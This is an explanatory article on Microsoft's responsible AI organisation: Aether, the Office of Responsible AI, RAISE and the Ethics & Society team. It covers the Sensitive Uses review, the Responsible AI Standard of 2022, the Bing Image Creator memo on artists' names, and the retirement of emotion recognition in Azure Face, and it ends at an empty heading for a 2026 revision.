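# Microsoft's Ethics & Society team and its place alongside the Office of Responsible AI, Aether and RAISE

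## The four groups and where each sat in Microsoft

Microsoft uses the term "responsible AI" for its efforts to keep AI systems in line with a set of ethical principles. Until March 2023, four groups inside the company shared that work. Aether, a committee of experts, advised senior leaders. The Office of Responsible AI (ORA) wrote the company's rules and reviewed risky uses of AI. RAISE, short for Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, supplied systems and tools that helped engineers follow the rules. Ethics & Society, a team of designers, researchers, engineers and ethicists, worked on the design of particular products alongside the people building them.

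ORA could set requirements for every team that built AI, while Aether and Ethics & Society gave advice. In its first years, Aether also ran the review of risky uses. The Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives, sat above all four groups and made the final decision on the most sensitive cases.

| Group | Start | Head | Place in the company | Task | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aether | 2016 or 2017 | Eric Horvitz | Company-wide committee | Expert advice on new AI questions | Recommended; ran the Sensitive Uses review until 2019 |
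| Ethics & Society | Before February 2019 | Mira Lane | Inside an engineering division | Design and research with product teams | Recommended |
| ORA | 2019 | Natasha Crampton | Corporate office under Microsoft's president | Rules, training, case reviews, public policy | Set company-wide rules; ran the Sensitive Uses review from 2019 |
| RAISE | By January 2021 | Unclear | Central group serving engineering | Systems and tools for following the rules | Unclear |

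### Aether

Eric Horvitz, a director at Microsoft's research division, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the Aether Committee, which Horvitz chaired. Aether stands for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research. The *Aether Committee* page of Horvitz's website and Microsoft's short 2020 paper *Our approach to responsible AI* both date the founding to 2016. Microsoft has since used 2017, in the timeline of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) and in a feature article about its responsible AI work. The dates may differ because the sources count different events as the start, since Horvitz's page also gives 2017 as the committee's first year.

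The committee drew its members from research, engineering, ethics, law and policy, and gave much of its work to expert working groups. By 2020 there were six, covering sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, explaining AI reasoning, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. Besides advising, Microsoft said, the groups helped build several software tools, including Fairlearn, which helps data scientists find and reduce unfairness in a model, and InterpretML, which helps them explain a model's behavior. Aether's work therefore overlapped with RAISE's toolmaking.

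Aether also helped draft Microsoft's six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The company had written an earlier set in 2016 and published the six in 2018, in *The Future Computed*. Microsoft's 2026 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* still uses them, and a diagram in it shows transparency and accountability as the foundation under the other four. The principles are too broad for an engineer to work out from them what to build or leave out, and all four groups spent much of their time on that problem.

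Aether's influence came from its access to the top of the company. When a case raised a new question, the committee took it to the Senior Leadership Team, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. It also assembled temporary teams from across Microsoft to spend weeks or months studying a single new and possibly disruptive technology, in what it called Laser studies. Such teams examined GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code, and the language model GPT-4, and advised the product teams months before either became generally available. This account comes from the website of Eric Horvitz, the committee's chair, and does not cover what the product teams changed as a result.

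### Ethics & Society

Ethics & Society grew out of a design manager job in Microsoft's AI and Research group, which Mira Lane accepted on condition that the work include ethics. Lane, who had been a developer, a program manager and a designer, told Sam Charrington in TWIML AI's February 2019 podcast *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane* that she had returned to Microsoft from a three-month sabbatical feeling "really unsettled" about where technology was going, and had asked around for a post in AI. She did not give the year. The group was turning research into products, and the step between the two had become short. Lane thought this was the moment to make "responsible innovation" a formal practice. By the time of the podcast she was Partner Director for Ethics and Society.

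Lane's team sat inside an engineering group that handled speech, language and vision technologies, much closer to unfinished products than a company-wide committee could be. The team gave product teams recommendations and asked any that disagreed to come back with their own evidence. Lane mentioned no power to stop a product, so the team's effect must have depended on whether product managers chose to listen. Its existence must also have depended on the managers of the one engineering division it belonged to.

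### The Office of Responsible AI and the Sensitive Uses review

In 2019 Aether helped set up a permanent office, ORA, which took over several of the committee's functions. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, became head of ORA. The ChIPs Network speaker biography *Natasha Crampton* describes her as Microsoft's first Chief Responsible AI Officer, a title she still held in 2026.

Crampton reports to Brad Smith, according to her *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (Microsoft, 2023). Smith, who co-founded Aether, thus came to supervise the office that took over part of Aether's work. By then he also co-chaired a Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, whose responsibilities include Microsoft Research. Aether and ORA had seats on the council, as did senior business managers accountable for putting the rules into practice. By 2024, a committee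 of Microsoft's board of directors oversaw the whole program.

ORA sets internal policy, including who is responsible for what; prepares employees and customers to apply that policy; reviews individual cases; and works on laws and norms outside the company. Its main set of rules is the Responsible AI Standard, which it wrote with Aether's experts and first circulated inside Microsoft in the fall of 2019.

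The case reviews are where power most plainly passed from Aether to ORA. An Aether working group proposed in 2017 that Microsoft single out certain uses of AI for special examination before deployment, under the name Sensitive Uses. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the criteria have hardly changed since. A proposed product or service is sensitive if its use or misuse has a significant probability of:

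- causing an individual significant physical or psychological injury;
- having a serious negative effect on an individual's legal position or life opportunities, such as immigration status, rights in a criminal case, or access to credit, housing, education, employment or healthcare;
- restricting or undermining an individual's human rights, including privacy, freedom of movement, freedom of expression and peaceful assembly.

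Because misuse counts as well as use, a team cannot escape review by showing that its own purpose is harmless.

While Aether ran the review, its working group discussed the cases and took the difficult and novel ones to the full committee, which consulted senior leaders where questions remained. Microsoft's public training unit *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the route under ORA. An employee who spots a possible sensitive use reports it through a central tool. The report goes to a local Responsible AI Champ, whom management has appointed to advise colleagues on these matters. The Champ and ORA gather the facts with the team concerned, assess the likely effects on individuals and society, and look for guidance in earlier cases. If they find none, or need more expertise, the Champ presents the case to Aether's Sensitive Uses working group. It can then go to the full Aether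 Committee and to the Senior Leadership Team, which decides novel, high-stakes cases. The Champ and ORA then advise the project team on safeguards, on narrowing the project, or occasionally on dropping it.

In this description, ORA controlled the intake and the ordinary cases, while Aether's experts still deliberated on cases without a precedent. According to Horvitz's website, ORA operates the entire review, while Aether turns its attention to questions at the frontier of the technology. Cases do not pass through Ethics & Society in either account.

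Microsoft processed more than 200 reviews between July 2019 and January 2021, about eleven a month, according to Crampton's Microsoft blog post, *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*. She wrote that the number rose after March 2020, when teams and customers turned to AI in response to Covid-19. She did not break the total down by outcome, so the share of refusals is unknown.

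She did describe one refusal. A California police department wanted real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and on dashboard cameras during patrols. Microsoft turned the deal down because it judged this use premature, partly because the technology would have to work in uncontrolled surroundings and partly because the company wanted public debate and legislation to come first. Crampton dated the resulting red line to "as early as 2018", before ORA existed, so the refusal happened while Aether was in charge and cannot be one of the 200.

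The Microsoft training unit describes a very similar case, in which an unnamed law enforcement agency asked for face recognition in three settings. Aether's working group decided on each separately. It would not support identifying drivers at traffic stops, again because the use was premature, and the agency dropped that request after Microsoft explained the problem. Microsoft was willing to help build a trial version for checking people into prison and verifying prisoners' identities inside it, provided that humans kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. This could be the California case. If so, Microsoft's retelling reflects its later organization, because it includes ORA.

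### Hub and spoke, and the little that is public about RAISE

In the January 2021 post, Crampton also described a "hub-and-spoke" structure that Microsoft had borrowed from its privacy, security and accessibility programs. The hub consisted of three central groups, Aether, ORA and RAISE, which set a common standard for the whole company. In the spokes, staff in each division, including the Champs, carried out the work and were accountable for it.

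The Champs sit in engineering and sales teams. Microsoft explained in another training unit that they do this work on top of a full-time job, and the company wants them to inform decision-makers "instead of policing". They explain the principles to colleagues, help teams follow the prescribed practices, warn leaders about possible harms, and pass difficult cases upward. At the end of 2023 there were more than 140 Champs, over 50 of whom had joined that year.

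Crampton's post does not mention Ethics & Society, and it is unclear what to make of the omission. Her list of spokes was open-ended, and a full-time team inside one engineering division could have counted as a spoke. The Microsoft training unit mentions that some engineering groups have assembled their own teams to help them follow the company's rules, without naming any. But Lane's team was at work before the first version of the Standard, and it had a wider aim than compliance. She wanted every engineer to ask who would use a technology and what could go wrong.

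RAISE was named as part of the hub, but less information is available about it than about the other groups. Crampton wrote half a sentence about it, saying that it helped engineering groups carry out responsible AI processes through systems and tools. Brian Green, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, and Daniel Lim, of the World Economic Forum, were equally brief in *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech* (2020). They summarized a study of Microsoft and listed the same three groups in the hub, again without Ethics & Society. Neither Crampton nor Green and Lim named RAISE's head or said when it began.

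The date on Green and Lim's article, February 25, 2020, is probably a mistake for 2021, so it does not establish that RAISE existed by February 2020. The Markkula Center republished the article in March 2021, and Microsoft's own 2020 paper covers Aether and ORA but not RAISE. That would fit with RAISE starting during 2020, though Microsoft may have left the group out of a two-page paper.

In the January 2021 post, Crampton described a plan for a "paved road", a collection of tools and practices that would let engineers meet the requirements within their everyday work. It was to be built on AzureML, Microsoft's platform for developing machine-learning models. This sounds like RAISE's job, but she did not assign it to RAISE by name.

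The group's later history is also unclear. Microsoft (2021) still listed it in a March article on Adobe's blog. In the Microsoft training unit on governance, however, the central bodies are the Senior Leadership Team, ORA and Aether. Crampton named Aether and ORA, but not RAISE, when she described the Responsible AI Council in May 2023. The governance diagram in the 2024 transparency report has only a box for "Engineering". In 2024 Sarah Bird, chief product officer for responsible AI, was driving implementation across Microsoft's products, according to Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*. Her task resembles the one RAISE had, but this is not evidence that her team came out of RAISE.

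### Lane's argument for two levels

In the February 2019 podcast, Charrington asked Lane where in a company work like her team's should sit. She said everywhere, and admitted that this was "a terrible answer". She added that Microsoft had a corporate-level advisory board, by which she meant Aether, but that it could not "live alone" and needed a partner in the engineering organization, such as her own team, to turn principles into practice.

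Lane thought the partnership helped both the board and the engineering team. The engineering team would apply a principle to a real product and report where it had worked and where it had not. It would also run into problems the board had not thought of, and the board could respond with a broader principle for everyone. Lane was arguing for her own team, on a podcast series that Microsoft sponsored, and though she called the partnership "really powerful", she gave no example of a principle that had changed because of it. The process she described is still plausible. The Champs later gave Microsoft people in many divisions who could report problems upward, but they had other full-time jobs, while Lane had in mind a team with time to do research and solve problems alongside the engineers.

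She expected either level to fail without the other. A corporate body alone would decline into "PR speak", while engineering teams alone would each take their own approach, and their combined work might never fulfill the principles the company had announced.

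## How Ethics & Society worked with product teams

Ethics & Society advised on products while engineers were still building them. Arathi Sethumadhavan, the team's head of user research, said in 2020 on The PolicyViz Podcast's *Episode #185* that the team dated from about April 2018 and that Lane had led a similar group before that. She said projects began with a "formal handshake" with a product team's leaders, and that Ethics & Society worked closely with teams that showed strong interest in what it offered. The cases its members describe therefore come largely from product teams whose managers had already agreed to listen to its advice.

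Employees in Microsoft's Cognition group, which worked on computer vision and augmented reality, had a further reason to take an interest, because each agreed on a personal responsible AI goal with a manager during the twice-yearly performance evaluation. Green and Lim wrote that Microsoft was extending this practice to other teams, but they did not say what happened to employees who missed their goals.

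### The meeting-room device

Lane's most detailed example, on the TWIML AI podcast, was a device that Microsoft showed at Build, its developer conference. It recognized who was in a meeting room and transcribed what they said. As a manager, Lane loved the idea of a record of who attended and what they agreed to do. Her team looked into how other people in the room might feel about it.

The researchers considered different types of meetings and the people whom recording might affect differently, such as introverts, women and minorities. Then they interviewed people about the device. They found that monitoring a room changes how people behave, especially women, minorities and junior staff. Some people might talk less, and having a manager in the room as well as a recorder could change behavior again. Lane said that none of this was novel, and she gave no figures, so the interviews mainly confirmed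 that a known effect applied to this product. She was not sure whether the effect made meetings better or worse.

Charrington, the podcast's host, admitted that his first instinct was to hide the device so nobody would react to it. Lane told him not to. People cannot object to a recorder they do not know about, and her team wanted a design that put privacy first and let people opt in.

The right design also depended on the kind of meeting. In a brainstorm it hardly matters who had which idea, but in a meeting about shipping a product, people need to know who took on which task. So while the engineers kept developing the device, Ethics & Society prepared alternatives. Lane spoke of options A to E, which the product team could try out and combine. She thought it important to bring concrete proposals because engineers might not have time to think the problem through themselves.

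The product team did not have to accept any of the options. Lane said there was no hard set of rules, partly because meetings differ so much. She did not say which option the product team chose, so it is unclear how much of the advice ended up in the device.

### A synthetic voice and its contract terms

On The PolicyViz Podcast, Sethumadhavan described a case with a clearer outcome. Custom Neural Voice, a Microsoft service, needs only 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances to build a synthetic version of a person's voice. Customers could use it to make a voice say things its owner never said. It could also help people with speech impairments, who would have lost that help if Microsoft had withheld it.

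Ethics & Society interviewed voice actors, whose jobs the service might threaten. The team used those conversations to write guidelines on how open a company using the service must be with the actors, and these became part of Microsoft's terms and conditions. Microsoft also vetted business customers before giving them access. After research with people with speech impairments, the team wrote separate guidelines for serving them. It also studied how to tell listeners that a voice is artificial.

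Listeners tend to assume that a realistic voice belongs to a highly capable system, even when they have been told it is a machine, so the team advised against realistic voices in certain situations. Making every voice sound robotic would also have caused problems, because a poor synthetic voice can be disturbing to listen to.

In this case, the team's advice became binding on the customers who signed the contract. Ethics & Society presumably could not have changed Microsoft's terms by itself, so the service's managers must have agreed. Sethumadhavan was describing her own team's success, but Green and Lim also cited Custom Neural Voice as a product that showed the effects of Microsoft's responsible AI work. They credited the company's principles and tools in general and did not mention Ethics & Society.

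### Judgment Call and the public toolkit

Ethics & Society could not work alongside every product team, so it also published some of its methods for people to use on their own. In Microsoft Design's article *Responsible innovation*, Lane announced a public toolkit with three methods: Judgment Call, harms modeling and Community Jury. She presented it as a way to share what the team had learned, and using it was optional.

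Judgment Call is a card game about the harm a product might do. Lane told TWIML AI that nobody wants to share the bad side of a technology, and that her group was trying to make it acceptable. At all-hands meetings, it had people who presented a technology show its "dark side" as well. The game does something similar on a smaller scale. A round goes as follows, according to UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, part of a collection of ethics methods for designers:

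1. The players choose a product or a fictional scenario, such as a voice recognition system in a car.
2. They list the people it affects directly or indirectly, and those it excludes.
3. Each player draws cards that set an ethical principle, a stakeholder and a star rating. A wild card from the start of the game adds one more.
4. The player writes a review of the product as that stakeholder, with the rating on the card.
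5. The players share their reviews and discuss the harms in them.

In Lane's example, the stakeholder is a woman in a car and the rating is one star. She would probably write that she had to yell a lot and the system did not recognize her. Lane did not say which principle was on the card, though fairness or inclusiveness would fit. She added that most of Microsoft's systems were not tuned for a diverse range of people, so the complaint was realistic. The players then have a specific fault to track and fix, perhaps by checking whether the training data contains enough women's voices.

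The rating card lets an engineer criticize the product without seeming disloyal to colleagues, because anyone who draws one star has to find something wrong with it. In *Judgment Call the Game*, Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy (2019) connected the method with design fiction and with value sensitive design, which starts from what the people affected by a technology care about.

But players invent the reviews, and they may know little about the stakeholders they are playing. Microsoft Design cautioned that the game does not replace research with real users. The principle cards also carry Microsoft's six AI principles, which steers players toward the kinds of harm the company has already named. A product review also makes it harder to question whether the product should exist at all.

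### Harms modeling and Community Jury

Harms modeling is a more systematic way to anticipate problems. Lane compared it to threat modeling, in which security engineers work out how someone might attack a system before anyone does. A team starts with the purpose of the technology and the people it could affect, including non-customers. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* also includes bystanders, future generations, and even places such as historic buildings and sacred spaces.

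For each stakeholder, the team asks what that person values and how the technology could help or hurt them. It then describes possible harms using four sentence templates, one each for intended use, unintended use, system error and deliberate misuse. For Lane's car, a system-error sentence might read, "If voice recognition failed to function properly when used for navigation, then a woman driving could experience dangerous distraction."

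Next the team rates each type of harm by its severity, scale, probability and frequency, and gives it an overall potential of low, moderate or high. In a completed example from Microsoft, which covers ten types, emotional distress, loss of privacy and manipulation have a high potential, while economic loss and physical damage have a low one. The ratings help a team decide which problems to work on first, but they are judgments, and two teams could rate the same product differently. The method does not set a level of harm at which a team must stop.

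Community Jury lets product teams hear from people their technology will affect, whom the other two methods only imagine. It adapts the citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear from experts and deliberate on a question. Members of the product team explain the technology to a varied group of these people, and a neutral moderator leads the discussion. Microsoft Design recommended sessions of at least an hour and a half to three hours, so that jurors have time to absorb the information and work on solutions with the product team. Unlike participants in a typical focus group, jurors can question the engineers and help redesign the product.

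Sethumadhavan's researchers ran such juries, and she told The PolicyViz Podcast that hearing people's concerns directly had a powerful effect on product teams. The jury's verdict did not bind the teams. Microsoft Design says the jurors offer concerns and ideas, and the product's decision-makers learn from them.

It is hard to tell how widely people outside Microsoft used these methods. Neither the Community Jury entry in the OECD's *Responsible innovation toolkit* nor the OECD entry for Judgment Call contains any use cases, though users may not have reported them.

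Microsoft kept publishing the toolkit after Ethics & Society closed, but later stopped presenting two of its three methods to developers. In October 2024, a year and a half after the closure, Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* page still presented harms modeling, Judgment Call and Community Jury, along with guidance on sustainability. Microsoft had rewritten the page by July 2025. In May 2026 the page was about "responsible engineering". Of the earlier material, it kept only the sustainability guidance and harms modeling, the one method of the three that a developer can do alone. It called harms modeling an "informal framework", a qualification missing from the 2024 version. The page also had new links to documents about the capabilities and limits of Microsoft's AI products. Staff may still use Judgment Call and Community Jury, but Microsoft no longer recommends them on that page.

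### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 Ethics & Society examined Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that used OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written prompts into pictures. Former employees and the company disagree about what came of the team's advice. The newsletter Platformer obtained the team's memo and reported on it in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

The testers had typed prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography. The resulting images were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works", according to the memo. The team concluded that the tool could harm artists' brands and that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's. It also thought few artists had probably agreed to the use of their work as training data. It objected to new terms from OpenAI that gave users full ownership of the images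 they created. The team argued that if a generator reproduces someone's work, it is ethically suspect to say that the person who typed the prompt owns the result.

Much of the memo concerned Microsoft's reputation, which was a sensible choice for a team that had to persuade. Lane had told TWIML AI that ethics made more sense to colleagues when her team could present it as a way to improve the product, and a warning about bad publicity appeals to a similar interest.

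The memo listed several remedies, two of which Platformer described. Microsoft could stop users from putting living artists' names in prompts, and it could create a marketplace that showed an artist's own work for sale when someone searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft adopted neither and launched the tool in a handful of test countries in October 2022 anyway. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. In the reply Platformer reported, Microsoft did not identify the changes or specify whether "responsible AI team" meant ORA.

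Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could have made other changes while leaving out these two. One may be a promise in an early FAQ about the tool, quoted in PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access*, that living artists could report their names to Microsoft, which would then limit images associated with them. It is unclear whether this was in place at the October launch. It was weaker than the block in the memo, which would have protected every living artist from the start. Artists had to know about the tool and ask, and Microsoft promised only to "limit" the images.

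About a year after the test launch, OpenAI adopted something close to the first remedy. According to OpenAI's *About DALL·E 3*, the company designed DALL-E 3, the next version of its image generator, to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. In October 2023, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, published an instruction showing how this worked in ChatGPT. If a user named an artist who had produced work in the last 100 years, ChatGPT was to replace the name with three adjectives for the artist's style, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium.

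The rule covered more artists than the memo had proposed, including dead ones such as Picasso, but it protected them less, because replacing an artist's name with a description of the style still steers the generator toward similar pictures. Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* noted that users could write such detailed descriptions themselves. Reid Southen, a concept artist, told the outlet that the protections felt "like a charade".

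OpenAI kept a version of the block in its next image generator. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a refusal, added in response to concerns among creative people, when a user asks for the style of a living artist. OpenAI still allowed the styles of whole studios, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*.

By June 2026, Bing Image Creator offered DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and a Microsoft model, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*. Microsoft still invited living artists to ask for limits, and had extended the offer to celebrities and organizations. It did not mention a general block on artists' names or a marketplace for their work. OpenAI's refusals may also apply when Bing uses OpenAI's models, but the instruction Willison published was written for ChatGPT. There is no public evidence that the memo influenced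 OpenAI, which had many complaints from artists to respond to.

### Turning ORA's principles into rules

A former employee told Platformer that people on product teams would look at ORA's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The employee said Ethics & Society showed them how, and wrote its own rules where none existed. This is close to the role Lane had wanted an engineering team to play alongside a corporate body.

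The employee's mention of "rules" seems to conflict with Lane's statement that there was no hard set of rules. But Lane was talking about one device in 2018 or 2019, and the team may have become more prescriptive as it gained experience. The employee probably meant something like the synthetic voice guidelines. Ethics & Society worked out what a company owes the person whose voice it copies by talking to actors, but customers weren't bound by the answer until Microsoft put it into its terms. The team had an equally specific rule ready for artists' names, but Microsoft launched without it, by the employees' account.

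## The Responsible AI Standard of June 2022 and who did what under it

Product teams had much the same trouble with ORA's first rules as with its principles. Microsoft piloted version 1 of the Responsible AI Standard, which dates from the fall of 2019, in ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. In the January 2021 Microsoft post, Crampton wrote that these teams liked the examples of how problems arise but sometimes struggled with the "open-endedness" of what they had to consider. They wanted concrete requirements and criteria, more tools and templates, and a closer fit with how they already built software.

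Crampton was by then showing employees a preview of version 2. Microsoft published the finished text about seventeen months later, in June 2022.

### Who wrote version 2

More than 30 research scientists, lawyers, designers, engineers and other experts wrote the Responsible AI Standard, according to a Microsoft reference guide. In the description of a video about the Standard, Microsoft wrote that they came from engineering, Aether, Microsoft Research, and the legal and policy teams. Sarah Bird, who led the product development of Fairlearn, also contributed, according to her Microsoft profile.

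Neither the guide nor the video description mentions Ethics & Society, but its members may still have taken part. The team was part of an engineering division, so Microsoft may have counted them under engineering, and some of the designers in the working group may have come from the team.

The Standard drew heavily on research, some of it by Microsoft's own staff. The reference guide credits a fairness checklist that researchers designed with AI practitioners, and many of the checklist's items became requirements. On designing fairness tests, the guide cites a paper on "disaggregated evaluations", which measure a system's performance separately for different groups of people. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) argues that such tests are simple in concept but involve many choices, some of which affect the result, and that teams should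 document those choices.

Jacquelyn Krones, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on ethics inside a product group, as Lane had. The Human Show's *Jacquelyn Krones* (2018) introduced her as Principal for Ethics in Microsoft's AI Perceptions and MR group. It is unclear whether she belonged to Ethics & Society.

### Goals, requirements and recommendations

In version 2, Microsoft (2022) divided its six principles into 17 goals. Accountability has five goals, while transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety have three each. Privacy and security has two, and inclusiveness has one. Nine goals apply to every AI system, and the rest apply only under certain conditions. Goal F2, for example, covers systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare.

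Fourteen of the goals have numbered requirements, 87 in total, which teams must meet. The two privacy and security goals and the inclusiveness goal have no requirements of their own and refer teams to Microsoft's existing privacy, security and accessibility rules. Microsoft also lists recommended "tools and practices" under many goals, but a team can comply without following any of them.

Most of what the other three groups offered appears among the Standard's recommendations. The recommended tools include Fairlearn and InterpretML, which Aether's working groups had helped build, and Error Analysis, which helps engineers find the conditions under which a model fails. Error Analysis grew out of research co-written by Eric Horvitz, Aether's chair. Providing engineers with such tools was the kind of work RAISE did. Microsoft also recommends that teams work with user researchers, and under Goal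 F1 it suggests a Community Jury, one of the three methods in Ethics & Society's toolkit. The other two, harms modeling and Judgment Call, are absent.

Of the four groups, Microsoft names only ORA in the published text. But the company removed internal links, references and examples before release, so others may have been named in the version its employees used.

### The Impact Assessment

Under the Standard, a team must first write an Impact Assessment, which it typically does while deciding what the product is for. In ORA's template, Microsoft (2022) asks the team to describe each intended use, the people it affects, and the possible benefits and harms for each. The team also records how the system could fail and how people could misuse it. It then lists all the harms together and, for each, names a goal in the Standard that addresses it or suggests another remedy. The team must update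 the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

The assessment made compulsory some of the thinking that Ethics & Society had encouraged through harms modeling. The two also had a common intellectual background. Microsoft's reference guide credits the assessment's way of identifying stakeholders to value sensitive design, one of the traditions behind Judgment Call. To train employees for the assessment, ORA had developed a workshop called Envision AI with Project Tokyo, a team working on personal agent technology. Employees practiced on real scenarios in the workshop before assessing their own products.

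In a guide to the assessment, Microsoft (2022) uses the example of an invented system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in a hospital, designed for allocating beds and scheduling nurses. In a brainstorm, the team that designs it also thinks of insurers denying benefits for stays longer than predicted, staff refusing treatment because the system expects a full ward, and someone hacking the system to change nurses' shifts. The team concludes that all five are Sensitive Uses, the high-risk category described earlier, and reports the system to ORA. This procedure relies on the team to recognize the risk, so a careless brainstorm could prevent a case from reaching ORA.

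Before development starts, the team must obtain the approvals its division requires. The template sets a low minimum, under which the PM (the product or program manager) should verify that the assessment is complete. Reviewers also confirm that it drew on different kinds of expertise within the team, such as engineering, design and data science. A division could demand more, but Microsoft did not require an ethicist, a user researcher or anyone from ORA to approve every assessment. It also accepted marketing reports, alongside experiments and ethnographic studies, as evidence that a system suits its purpose, so a team could provide this evidence without the kind of research Ethics & Society did.

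### What ORA could decide

The published requirements divide the main decisions as follows.

| Matter | What the product team does | Who decides | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting development | Completes the Impact Assessment | Reviewers in the team's division | A1.1, A1.2 |
| Restricted Use | Checks the definitions and follows the restrictions | ORA, which defines these uses | A2.1 |
| Sensitive Use | Reports it to ORA | The Sensitive Uses review, which can add requirements | A2.2 |
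| Missed criteria for human oversight or for making the system understandable | Consults reviewers, and ORA if the use is sensitive, then plans how to manage the gap | Unclear | A5.7, T1.6 |
| Missed criteria in a special evaluation for a Sensitive Use | Documents the results | ORA | RS3.4 |
| Missed fairness targets | Reworks the design, then publishes any remaining gaps | Apparently the team, with its attorney | F1.6 to F1.9 |
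| Unresolved issue under the Standard | Escalates it to ORA | Unclear | RS3.9 |

Requirement RS3.4 gives ORA its strongest power over an individual product. When a Sensitive Use needs better performance than the system's ordinary uses, the team must evaluate the system separately for that use. If the system misses the required criteria, ORA reviews the results and decides how to proceed.

ORA has no equivalent power over ordinary uses. If operators in a test cannot tell when to override a system, the product team must consult the reviewers named in the Impact Assessment and write a plan for managing the problem until they can fix it. Microsoft does not forbid them from releasing the product in the meantime.

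Most decisions therefore stayed in the divisions, consistent with the hub-and-spoke structure. ORA influenced ordinary products mainly through the questions in its template and the text of the rules. Teams did not have to consult a group like Ethics & Society.

### A speech-to-text service under Goal F1

Goal F1, which concerns the quality of service that different demographic groups receive, shows most clearly how much a team could decide for itself. Microsoft traced its fairness requirements partly to a March 2020 academic study, which found that speech-to-text services across the industry had error rates nearly twice as high for some Black speakers as for white speakers. The study's abstract, on the Inclusive Design Research Centre's website, gives average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across the five services tested. The word error rate is the number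 of words a service gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words actually spoken.

Microsoft concluded that its pre-release testing had not covered enough of the variety in people's speech. It brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more data, which raised the question of how to approach communities respectfully.

In this hypothetical example, a team applies Goal F1 to a service with the study's average error rates. The release targets and improved rates below are invented.

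1. The team identifies groups that may get worse service, including combinations such as older Black speakers from one region.
2. It checks whether its data include enough speech from these groups and collects more where necessary.
3. It chooses word error rate as its measure and sets two targets. No group's rate may exceed 25%, and the difference between groups may not exceed 5 percentage points.
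4. It tests the service, which misses both targets. The rate for Black speakers is 10 points too high, and the difference between groups is 16 points.
5. It reworks the training data and the model, and consults an attorney about how to handle trade-offs. The rates fall to 24% and 17%. The service now meets the first target, but the difference is still 7 points.
6. It looks for factors that could justify the difference, such as background noise. The academic study found an equally large gap when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so different wording would be a poor excuse.
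7. It documents the results, decides how often to repeat the test, and publishes the remaining difference for customers. If the service is a platform that outside customers build on, this information goes into a Transparency Note, Microsoft's document on a system's capabilities and limits.

The team can then apparently release the service. Goal F1 does not require a reviewer or ORA to accept the 7-point difference. The team also chose the 5-point limit itself, and would have met both targets with a limit of 10.

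Two other requirements could bring in someone from outside the team. RS3.9 requires the team to escalate unresolved issues to ORA, but Microsoft does not define "unresolved", and a team might consider a difference resolved once it had been published. RS3.6 requires the team to consult its reviewers about targets that the system "no longer" meets, wording that fits a system that has deteriorated better than one that never met the target.

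Publication puts some pressure on the team, since few managers would want customers to see a large racial gap. It also leaves part of the decision to customers, who have to judge whether the service is good enough for the people they serve.

ORA would have a much larger role if a customer wanted the service to transcribe court hearings. Errors could then affect someone's legal position, so the team would have to report it as a Sensitive Use. If the review led to stricter criteria and the service didn't meet them, ORA would decide what happened next.

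Microsoft said the speech-to-text episode had taught it the value of bringing experts in early. But in Goal F1 it only recommends that teams work with subject experts, user researchers and members of the groups concerned. A team in a hurry could still leave all of them out, roughly as happened with speech-to-text.

### The end of emotion recognition in Azure Face

When Microsoft published the Standard, it also announced that Azure Face, its cloud service for detecting and analyzing faces, would no longer infer people's emotional states, gender or age, or report on their smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company closed these features to new customers on June 21, 2022, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023, to stop using them.

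Microsoft presented the change as part of bringing Azure Face into line with the Standard, and discussed it under Goal A3, "fit for purpose", which requires a team to document how well a model's output represents what it is supposed to represent. Microsoft's guide to the Impact Assessment gives emotion recognition as an example of a poor fit, because a smile is visible but an emotion is an internal state. Experts inside and outside the company had also pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, and that the link between expression and feeling may not hold across regions and groups.

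This argument does not apply to every feature on the list, since a beard is plainly visible in a photo. For features like that, the better reason is the risk of misuse, and Microsoft did warn that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. The company kept the features for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. It did not say whether that included emotion recognition, to which the scientific objection would still apply.

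Outside criticism, as well as the Standard, contributed to Microsoft's decision to eliminate face analysis tools. *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (Hill, 2022) reported that activists and academics had objected to such software for years and that Microsoft was acknowledging some of their criticisms. Microsoft mentioned consulting internal and external researchers but did not say which group made the decision. ORA may have insisted on the change, or the Azure team may have decided on its own.

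Microsoft also began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition, as it already did for Custom Neural Voice. In June 2022, Microsoft attributed the restrictions on the voice service to its responsible AI program, including a Sensitive Uses review. It did not mention Ethics & Society's work with voice actors, though both the program and that work could have shaped the restrictions.

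### The 2026 revision

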